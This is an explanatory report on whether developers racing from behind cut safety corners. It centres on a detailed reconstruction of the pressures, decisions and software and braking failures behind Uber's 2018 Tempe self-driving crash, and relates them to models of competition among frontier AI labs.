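# Do developers racing to catch up cut safety corners? Uber's 2018 crash, comparable cases and frontier AI labs

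## What racing from behind means, and what safety culture is

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing failures to an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that built and tested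 the cars. Uber had founded ATG only in 2015, six years after Google began work on self-driving cars. Did Uber take risks because it was behind? If so, should we expect the same of other companies that trail in a technology race, including those now competing to build the most capable AI systems?

### Three claims about racing

The idea that racing from behind is dangerous combines at least three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

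- The catch-up claim: a developer takes more risk when it is behind than the same developer would take if it were ahead.
- The laggard claim: developers that trail take more risk than developers that lead.
- The race claim: racing makes every competitor less safe than it would be without rivals, the leader included.

Testing the catch-up claim means comparing a developer with itself, when behind and when ahead. Nobody can observe Uber in 2017 both behind Google and ahead of it, so the best evidence comes from experiments that vary a player's position and hold the rest fixed. Firms that lost or gained a lead while their staff and technology stayed much the same can also help, as can internal documents in which managers give a rival's progress as their reason for dropping a safeguard. The laggard claim needs a comparison across firms, such as accidents per mile driven, with some adjustment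 for each firm's experience. The race claim needs a comparison across whole markets or periods, to see whether developers spend less on safety once they have a rival, since everyone inside a single race feels the same pressure.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round of a race. A Safe choice moved a player one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants who had fallen behind tended to choose Unsafe more than those who were ahead. This supports the catch-up claim only tentatively, because that analysis was not preregistered.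 However, the winners had, on average, chosen Unsafe more often than the losers.

There is no contradiction here, because unsafe development is faster, so players who take the risk tend to end up in front. Position and risk-taking affect each other, and a simple comparison of leaders with laggards can't separate the two effects. If the leaders in some industry had worse safety records than the laggards, that would count against the laggard claim but not against the catch-up claim.

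Some well-known cases count against the simple claim that developers who are behind cut more corners. If Anyone Builds It's essay *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing, whose managers downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX. Both were giants of their industries at the time and still are. Two notorious examples cannot show how often industry leaders cut corners, though, and a giant can be behind on one product. How far behind a developer is may also matter. A 2022 draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. A capable laggard that badly wants to stop its opponent from winning will cut corners in this model, while one that is hopelessly far behind has little reason to. An average over all trailing developers could therefore hide a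 strong effect among those close to the leader.

Of the three claims, the race claim has the longest history in theoretical work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each with an incentive to finish first by skimping on precautions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, described how this happens between companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. One company moves money from safety to speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others do the same to recover their places. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer that they all hold back, but none gains by holding back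 alone. A price war has the same structure, except that it benefits customers.

Late entrants deserve special attention because a large lead changes the incentives. Askell and colleagues note that the further a front-runner is ahead of the company in second place, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. Drug companies also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear the consequences of their own failures. Gupta (2020), summarising a study of aviation, reports preliminary findings of a "gentle race to the top" on safety.

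Writers on AI risk differ on how much of this is settled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments" wherever speed brings a decisive advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, stating that competition does not always reduce safety and that anyone who claims it does must show this for the specific setting. The aviation and drug examples favour the more cautious view.

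### Late entrants, catch-up pressure and its look-alikes

A late entrant is a developer that starts serious work on a technology after at least one rival has a substantial lead. The term describes a company's history, not its current position, since a late entrant can take the lead and leave a pioneer behind. Late entry is not always a handicap. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of arriving second, including the chance to build on the front-runner's research and to act with a clearer view of the market and the regulations. A company that expects to profit from those advantages can take its time.

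Catch-up pressure is pressure on decisions that comes from being behind a rival. Corner-cutting means dropping, weakening or skipping a safeguard to gain speed, money or performance. The definition depends on the reason for the decision, so it applies even if no harm results. A company that left out a safeguard because it didn't know it needed one has made a different kind of mistake.

Several other conditions produce the same failures as catch-up pressure, and this is the main difficulty in using any single accident as evidence.

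Ordinary schedule pressure is the most common of them. Every project has deadlines, with or without a rival. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster?* (2025) recounts how NASA ignored engineers' warnings and pressed its teams to proceed despite known risks before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. No other country had flown a shuttle by then, so NASA had no rival shuttle programme to catch up with.

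Lack of money can also lead a company to cut back on safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how the company behind the Bhopal gas disaster, which killed thousands of people in India, neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell. A plant that is losing money will save on maintenance whether a competitor is ahead of it or the market for its product has shrunk. Competitive pressure may still explain the neglect at Bhopal, and the overview says people often attribute it to that.

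Inexperience is another possible explanation. ATG gave the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no background in safety management. A young organisation may lack a safeguard because nobody in it has yet seen the accident it prevents. Inexperience is especially hard to separate from catch-up pressure because late entrants are usually also the newest to the work.

These alternatives are hard to rule out in the Uber case. ATG switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and the reason on record is that Volvo's radar might interfere with ATG's own. ATG also went from two operators per car to one, which it described as an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The second reason sounds more like hurry, but a company with no rivals might also want more test cars on the road. The NTSB's findings and its statement of probable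 cause mention no rival and no deadline. Blaming catch-up pressure therefore requires other evidence that Uber would have decided differently had it been in front.

### Safety culture and safety management

The NTSB acknowledges that safety culture has no single definition. Its own wording draws on a 1993 definition from a British body, the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. Under that definition, an organisation's safety culture is the product of the individual and group values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour that determine how committed the organisation is to managing safety and how well it does so. Human Factors 101's *Safety culture* also quotes the committee's next sentence, which describes a good culture as one in which people communicate on a basis of mutual trust, agree that safety matters, and have confidence that preventive measures work.

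In *Why is organisational culture important?*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes culture as "the way we do things around here" and warns of a "natural, unconscious bias for production over safety". That warning applies directly to companies under pressure to catch up. Their engineers may skip a test without being told to, because they know how far ahead the rival is and sense that asking for another week would be unwelcome.

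Safety culture has a weakness as an explanation of accidents, because investigators mostly examine a company's culture after something has gone wrong, when every lapse looks like a sign of poor culture. Surveys of staff perceptions, which HSE recommends as a starting point, can at least measure it before an accident.

A safety management system (SMS) is a written framework of responsibilities, procedures and checks, the formal counterpart to safety culture. *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes it as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk". An SMS has four parts, which a restaurant kitchen can illustrate.

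- Safety policy sets objectives and makes particular people responsible for them. The owner writes down that any cook may throw out meat that smells wrong, whatever it cost, and names the person who answers for food safety on each shift.
- Safety risk management identifies hazards and decides what to do about them, ideally before they arise. Before buying a deep fryer, the owner works out how it could start a fire, moves it away from the gas rings and hangs a fire blanket beside it.
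- Safety assurance checks that the controls work in practice. Someone reads the refrigerator thermometer every evening, and the owner looks through the log each week to see whether anyone has been filling it in from memory.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. New cooks learn why raw chicken goes on the bottom shelf, and hear about the time it didn't.

The second and third parts form a loop. When a check reveals a problem, the FAA wants the organisation to ask whether people were using the control as intended. If they weren't, managers correct the practice, and if they were, the control itself is inadequate and goes back to risk management for redesign. An organisation without assurance doesn't ask this question, so its rules can stop working without anyone noticing.

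Paperwork does not guarantee any of this. FAA's *Safety Management System* describes culture as an intangible but critical part of the system, and HSE says culture can influence safety as much as the management system does.

Safety redundancy is an independent layer of protection that still works when another layer fails. Two smoke alarms in a house provide it if each runs on its own battery, but not if both run off the same mains circuit, where one blown fuse disables both. In the Uber car, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, could have served as one such layer and a second operator as another. The NTSB notes that the effect of removing a layer depends on which others remain and how capable they are. Two decisions that each look tolerable alone can be dangerous together, particularly when different teams make them for different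 reasons.

### From a lag to an accident, and on to the leader

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Like ATG's failures, theirs can hurt people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing such harm because they do not bear its full cost. They add that customers can do little to correct this, because few can judge how safe a complex model is. Frontier developers also differ greatly from ATG. A car crash is sudden and leaves a wreck for investigators to examine, while some of the harms Askell and colleagues discuss, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are diffuse and hard to trace to any one company.

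Six linked conditions must all hold for catch-up pressure to explain an accident and for that accident to matter to the wider race.

1. A lag. A rival is well ahead, and the trailing developer's managers believe that this threatens them.
2. Internal deadlines. Managers turn the worry into targets, such as a date for a demonstration or a number of test miles. Engineers may see only the date, which is one reason catch-up pressure is so hard to tell from ordinary schedule pressure afterwards.
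3. Removed safeguards. To meet the targets, people drop or weaken a protection, or never get round to building it.
4. Failures that nobody catches. An error occurs that the missing layer would have stopped. This can take a long time, and until then the shortcut looks free: ATG's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.
5. Harm. Luck plays a large part here, since the same uncaught error may meet an empty road or a pedestrian.
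6. The leaders' reaction. Companies at the front respond to the laggard's progress, or to its accident.

The early links concern what happens inside one company, and memos, testimony and test records can confirm or refute them. The last link is harder to predict, and informed people disagree even about its direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that when one developer announces a breakthrough, others rush out their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, expected fear of a backlash from the public and regulators to make developers want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant.

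## How Uber's lag shaped its test programme before March 2018

Companies seldom publish the memos and testimony that would show whether a rival's lead changed their decisions. Many of Uber's became public because Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber over trade secrets. The case went to trial in San Francisco in February 2018, six weeks before the crash, and Waymo's lawyers showed the jury Uber executives' texts and meeting notes. Details of the test programme itself came from leaked documents and interviews with employees. The trial evidence leaves little doubt that Uber's leaders knew they were behind and cared a great deal about it. How this affected decisions about test cars is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

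### From Google's partner to its rival

Uber and Google began as partners. In the summer of 2013 Google was negotiating a large investment in Uber, and Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, came to expect that Uber would one day use Google's self-driving cars in its own service. According to AP's *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*, he testified that the break came in 2014, when he heard rumours that Google planned a ride-hailing business. Google's internal documents support his account, as they included plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025. In 2015 Uber hired dozens of roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and set up ATG there.

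*Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (Anand) explains why Kalanick called self-driving cars an "existential threat" to Uber. A competitor that ran a similar service without paying drivers could charge less for every ride. Uber was also making losses with few historical parallels, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018), and driverless cars offered a way to stop paying drivers. Progress at Google therefore threatened Uber's main business, whether or not Uber ever built a self-driving car of its own.

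By late 2015 Kalanick was unhappy with the Pittsburgh team's progress and had begun talking to Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's project. Levandowski left Google in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto. Uber bought it that August for $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving programme.

Trial exhibits from this period show the pressure to catch up. In February 2016, Levandowski texted Kalanick, "I just see this as a race and we need to win," adding that second place is first loser. Levine and Somerville report for Reuters that Kalanick agreed with the sentiment in court, though he said he had first heard it from his high school football coach. In another text, Levandowski proposed a strategy "to take all the shortcuts we can find". Quartz's *Uber’s internal memos remind us not to detail shady-sounding schemes in writing* reproduces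 notes by John Bares, then director of the Pittsburgh centre, on the priorities Kalanick set in April 2016. According to the notes, "going slower is NOT an option anymore" and catching up was "the only reality that matters".

These exhibits show the pressure to catch up very clearly, but they are limited as evidence about safety. Waymo chose them to persuade a jury that Uber had bought stolen designs, and Uber regarded them as a distraction. Levandowski used the word "shortcuts" in a text he wrote months before Uber bought his company, and the published exchange does not mention vehicle testing. Kalanick denied hiring him to obtain Google's secrets, and the two companies settled the same month. Both men had also left by the time ATG made the decisions that mattered in Tempe. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, and Kalanick stepped down under pressure from investors a month later.

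One early episode does connect Uber's hurry to its test driving. Eighteen months after hiring the Carnegie Mellon engineers, Uber was carrying passengers in Pittsburgh with a safety driver and a "copilot" in the front seats. A few weeks later, according to an internal planning document that Anand saw, Levandowski set a goal of running cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected that this was too aggressive. Uber relented and kept both the safety driver and the copilot in the car when it launched its San Francisco trial in December 2016.

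It also launched the trial without the permits California required. On the first day a car ran a red light, which Uber blamed on human error, although the New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself. California stopped the trial, and Uber sent some of the cars to Arizona, where companies did not have to report how their cars performed. The engineers' objections had saved the second seat, but Uber was still hasty in its dealings with the regulator.

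### How far behind Uber was

Developers of self-driving cars commonly measure progress in miles per intervention, meaning the average distance a car drives before the human operator takes control. Uber's cars averaged 0.8 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017, down from 0.9 in late January, according to documents leaked to the news site Recode and reported by Morris (2017). Anand obtained a report on the same week's tests in Arizona, where the cars averaged 0.67 miles on a busy road in Scottsdale and 1.3 miles on a loop around Arizona State University.

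A year later the target was 13 miles per intervention, and Uber was having trouble meeting it. Waymo's cars had driven almost 5,600 miles per intervention in California the year before, and those of Cruise, owned by General Motors, more than 1,200. The Uber figure comes from a New York Times investigation published five days after the crash, which used about a hundred pages of internal documents and unnamed people familiar with Uber's operations. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* summarises the investigation's findings.

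Waymo's and Uber's figures are not strictly comparable, mainly because the companies counted different things, though at face value Waymo was more than 400 times better than a target Uber could not reach. In its report to California for the year to November 2016, Waymo gave 124 interventions in 636,000 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles. It also said there that its cars left autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not count. Uber's internal figure covered all interventions, which Uber told Anand could include the car handing back control towards the end of a trip. If "many thousands" meant 10,000, for example, counting them all would have cut Waymo's figure to about one every 64 miles.

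The driving also differed. Jalopnik describes two groups of Uber test drivers in the Phoenix area. One group put the cars into stressful situations that would have ended in a crash without intervention. The other gave rides to customers, and Uber encouraged those drivers to take over to prevent small discomforts such as a sharp turn. Both practices raise the number of interventions even if the software is no worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US Department of Transportation, also warned Anand against drawing conclusions from a single week, and thought the operators were often intervening out of caution.

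Uber kept a separate count that was closer to what California asked for. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes "critical" interventions as those in which the driver takes over to avoid harm or damage. On the university loop that week, the cars drove 449 miles without one. This sounds much better than 0.8 miles, but the distance is too short to prove much. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the result is compatible with a true rate of one critical intervention every 150 miles.

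Even so, Uber was well behind Waymo, though probably by much less than a factor of 400. Cruise reported to the same regulator as Waymo, so its 1,200 miles is a fairer comparison. By March 2018 Waymo was also testing without safety drivers in Chandler, another suburb of Phoenix. Daisuke Wakabayashi, a New York Times reporter quoted in Inverse's *Uber's Self-Driving Car Crisis Began Before Arizona Crash*, attributed part of the difference to Google's head start.

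### The goals for 2018

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in the summer of 2017 and at first saw little long-term value in the self-driving project. The Times reported that he considered closing it. It also reported that Uber planned to start a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018, and that Khosrowshahi was due to visit the Phoenix test site in April. Uber planned to drive him through difficult road conditions without the operator intervening.

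Business Insider published the fullest account of what these plans meant inside ATG, based on internal emails, meeting notes and interviews with seven unnamed current and former employees. The employees said ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and wanted to impress him with what people had begun to call "Dara's ride". A big public demonstration was to follow at the end of the year. Senior engineers were earning over $400,000 and directors around $1 million, so the leaders had a lot to lose personally.

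This pressure differs somewhat from the kind Kalanick's notes describe, because ATG's leaders were now worried about their own boss. A division whose boss doubts its value will want a good demonstration whether or not it has competitors. Uber's lag still mattered, because it was a large part of the case for closing ATG, and press reports were suggesting that Khosrowshahi close it.

Business Insider reported that in November 2017 Eric Hanson, of ATG's product team, circulated a requirements document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Uber used the term for hard braking, jerks and anything else that might startle a passenger. In March 2017 its cars had averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on the Scottsdale road and 7 on the university loop. One developer called the limit "an awfully high bar to meet" with such immature software.

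Engineers told Business Insider that tuning the car for comfort meant making it react to less of what it saw. That is a much quicker way to smooth the ride than improving the software. Two days after the requirements document went out, several ATG engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own.

The engineers said the reason was safety, since a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests a link between the two emails, but Business Insider quotes no document that connects them, and the engineers' reason is plausible because the software raised many false alarms. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but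 not its ability to brake hard.

Employees also complained that bonuses rewarded some staff for hitting milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had recently ended them. Uber conceded more about mileage. ATG had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of software quality, and Uber admitted in its November 2018 safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Taking control makes the mileage figure worse, so an operator who knows that managers are watching it may wait too long to intervene. Because Uber made this admission itself, it is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints about bonuses.

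Not all the employees blamed the demonstration. An engineer who had worked closely with Eric Meyhofer, ATG's head, thought the real problem was poor communication, with teams duplicating each other's work and not knowing which features others had switched off. Several employees described inadequate simulation and disorganised track testing, which can happen in any badly run project. Uber told Business Insider that it had reviewed its safety procedures and made many changes, and that it had "every confidence" in the team.

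The planned ride never took place on public roads. Business Insider attributes this to the crash, while Uber said that the cancellation of Khosrowshahi's visit was unrelated to the crash. Uber still wanted a demonstration six months after Herzberg's death. At a meeting in September 2018, Meyhofer's senior team heard that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

### From two operators to one

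The decision most clearly linked to these goals was to replace the two-person crew in each test car with a single operator who did both jobs. ATG made this change in September and October 2017, before the November emails. Until then, the person in the driver's seat had watched the road, ready to take over, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as an event tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October.

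ATG told the NTSB that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do while monitoring the road. Its other reason was that it wanted to run more test cars. The 254 operators ATG employed in Tempe at the time of the crash could cover twice as many shifts alone as in pairs. Business Insider's anonymous sources describe the same motive, saying that ATG could log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers.

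On paper the second person's job was to record data, so ATG could regard removing the role as a saving on clerical work. Employees saw it as the loss of a second person watching the road, and they pointed out that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to tag events. One software engineer compared this to "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". The Times also reported, again without naming anyone, that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

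According to Jalopnik's summary of the Times investigation, Uber moved to one operator when it merged its two groups of test drivers as part of the push towards its planned driverless service. This explanation fits the dates better than "Dara's ride" does, since the document limiting bad experiences came out only in November.

In November 2017 ATG stopped carrying passengers in its test cars, a service it had offered free, to concentrate on development and testing. Whatever the motive, this meant fewer people were riding in cars whose software was still unreliable, whereas some other decisions that autumn increased the risk to people.

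### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed Meyhofer, software chief Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December. Miller wrote that test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He added that several operators appeared to lack proper vetting or training, and that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles. That is far short of the 13-mile target, unless he was counting interventions that the target excluded.

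Miller was especially critical of how managers handled incidents. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* reports his account of one car that drove along the sidewalk for several metres and another that avoided a collision only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such events unreviewed for days or weeks. According to Packt, when he reported a near-crash in November 2017 and urged an investigation, he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". Miller had worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, and Gizmodo quotes him as writing that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its entire fleet for weeks after an incident like the one on the sidewalk.

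He asked Uber to cut its fleet by up to 85 per cent, to stop tests after any accident and to review every incident immediately, however minor. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also wanted a co-driver back in each vehicle. These requests went against the policy of running more cars. In Tempe, an 85 per cent cut would have left six of the 40 cars.

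Miller's account calls for some caution because he wrote the email shortly before leaving Uber, and by the time it became public he was working for a truck company led by Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But he wrote it before anyone had died, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, and The Information checked the email's claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees.

The executives did not reply to him, according to The Information's sources, though his superior told him that the team would look into it. In its public statement, Uber did not address the specific allegations but said that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road". *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that, according to Uber, an internal safety review had covered the information in the email. When ATG resumed testing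 on public roads in December 2018, each car again carried two people.

Miller reported damage much more often than the NTSB did. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", which would be about 14 times that month. The NTSB used ATG's records to count 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, about two a month, excluding the Tempe crash. Miller also described the cars hitting things ("We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles"), but in 33 of the NTSB's 37 cases another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two cases, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other. In the remaining two, passers-by vandalised a stationary test car.

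The most likely reason for the difference is that the NTSB counted only events in autonomous mode. Miller was complaining about the operators as well as the software, and an operator can scrape a car while driving it manually. The test programme's growth may explain some of the rest, because an 18-month average understates the number of incidents in the busiest month. If Miller's two figures refer to the same events, the fleet was covering about 50,000 miles a week in February 2018, up from about 20,000 in early 2017, according to IBTimes UK's figure for that period.

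ATG's records may also have been incomplete, which would be unsurprising if managers were as slow to look at incidents as Miller said. A high reporting threshold is a less convincing explanation, since the records included incidents involving vandalism and a bollard. The 25 rear-end collisions among the 37 do not necessarily rule out a software fault, because a car that brakes for no obvious reason is more likely to be hit from behind.

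## The Tempe crash, second by second

Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, left ATG's Tempe garage at 9:14 p.m. that Sunday to run an 11.2-mile test loop. By 9:58 the car was on its second lap, heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand of two through lanes. It was a standard Volvo XC90 to which ATG had added sensors, computers and software, together called the automated driving system (ADS). The ADS had been in control without a break for 19 minutes. The speed limit was 45 mph, the road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, pushing her bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further up the road.

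ATG gave investigators the car's logs, and the NTSB checked them against Volvo's recorders where the two overlapped. The timeline below condenses the NTSB's account of how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
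| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

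### Why the software did not expect her to cross

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls tracking history. It used the label to infer the object's goal. For example, it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The tracking history showed which way the object had been moving, but whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history and treated the object as new.

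This explains the pattern in the timeline. Just after each change of label, the software had only one position to work from and predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel north in the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in front of the Volvo, although the sensors had by then followed her across the turn lanes and most of the left lane.

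Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem. The software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, so it had no built-in assumption that they might cross elsewhere. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their measured speed and direction if the label stayed the same, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. ATG knew that people crossed mid-block. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and ATG trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, but it made no equivalent provision in the software.

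At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed its label for Herzberg again, and she was now partly in the Volvo's lane. It predicted that she would stay put, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was no longer possible.

ATG later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then ran the crash data through a version from September 2018. This version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. However, ATG ran the simulation itself, using the same crash that had prompted the changes. The result shows that the faults were fixable, but not how the new software would handle other unexpected situations.

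### Uber's own emergency braking

The car had two emergency braking systems, which press reports often treated as one. Fortune (2018) reported that "the car's automatic braking system was disabled". According to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Uber disabled the Volvo's factory system to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That phrase comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which uses it to explain a restriction in Uber's own software. The report separately notes that Volvo's system was also off, but gives no reason. Uber had different reasons for the two decisions, so they need to be assessed separately.

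ATG's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or required the deceleration to increase faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate known as jerk). The first threshold, equal to 0.71 g, is hard braking, but Tempe police found that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back the planned braking for one second, a delay called "action suppression", while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay ended early if the operator took over. ATG told the NTSB that without it, false alarms would have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable because other drivers had already run into the back of its test cars often.

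If the hazard was still there after the second, the software applied its maximum braking only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. This second stage was almost useless against an obstacle that stayed in the way. The software had declared an emergency because it could not avoid the collision within its own limits, and in Tempe the car was about 19 metres closer by the time it checked again. It could then apply maximum braking only if the obstacle had moved or the software had revised its assessment.

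Concern about false alarms is a better reason for the one-second delay than for not braking afterward to reduce the severity of a crash. If the system still detects a hazard after checking again, a false alarm is less likely, and braking would at least soften the impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a developmental system, but found that combining the two made testing less safe. The design also relied on the operator to act during that second but didn't alert her when it began, and in Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

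### What braking could have achieved

A simplified calculation, made for this report and not by the NTSB, shows how much each of these limits mattered. It assumes that the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.2 m/s) when the software recognised the emergency, about 22 metres from the point of impact, a distance derived from the logged speeds. It ignores brake lag and the gentle slowing already under way for a planned right turn.

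- Immediate braking at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²): the stopping distance is v²/2a = 19.2² ÷ (2 × 9.0), or about 20.5 metres. The car stops roughly 1.5 metres short of Herzberg.
- Immediate braking at Uber's cap of 7 m/s²: stopping would take about 26 metres, so the car reaches her at √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.
- Immediate braking under Uber's jerk limit as well: the deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ and would need 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. The car covers the 22 metres in about 1.22 seconds and hits her at 19.2 − ½ × 5 × 1.22² = 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph.

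The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone, the best-known part of the design, would have lowered it by only about 4 mph, or perhaps 8 mph counting the slowing already under way. The jerk limit mattered much more. ATG later raised it to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed in the same example to about 23 mph.

The NTSB gives no separate reason for the jerk limit. A low limit also makes the ride smoother, which ATG's leaders badly wanted that autumn, but the NTSB does not link the limit to that goal.

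The laboratory's Todd Humphreys estimated that braking over the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 mph, improving Herzberg's chance of survival. That is an average deceleration of about 6.5 m/s², with no allowance for the jerk limit. But the estimate also holds the time fixed. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it would have lost more speed before reaching her.

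Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, which might also have let Herzberg get out of the way. She was walking from left to right and the car hit her slightly to the right of its centre, so another half-metre or more might have taken her clear of it, though perhaps not the bicycle.

### Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo's factory system, called City Safety, included forward collision warning and AEB, and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving and switched off automatically when the ADS took over, which Volvo had made possible for ATG. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake at once.

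These were real engineering problems, but ATG solved them within nine months of the crash. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should take priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's warning and braking stayed on in autonomous mode. The incompatibility explains why ATG could not run both systems on the cars as built, but not why it tested on public roads before making them compatible. ATG may have been in a hurry, or it may have thought its own software and an attentive operator were enough protection.

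Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and applied the brakes 1.4 seconds before impact, even if the driver did nothing. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

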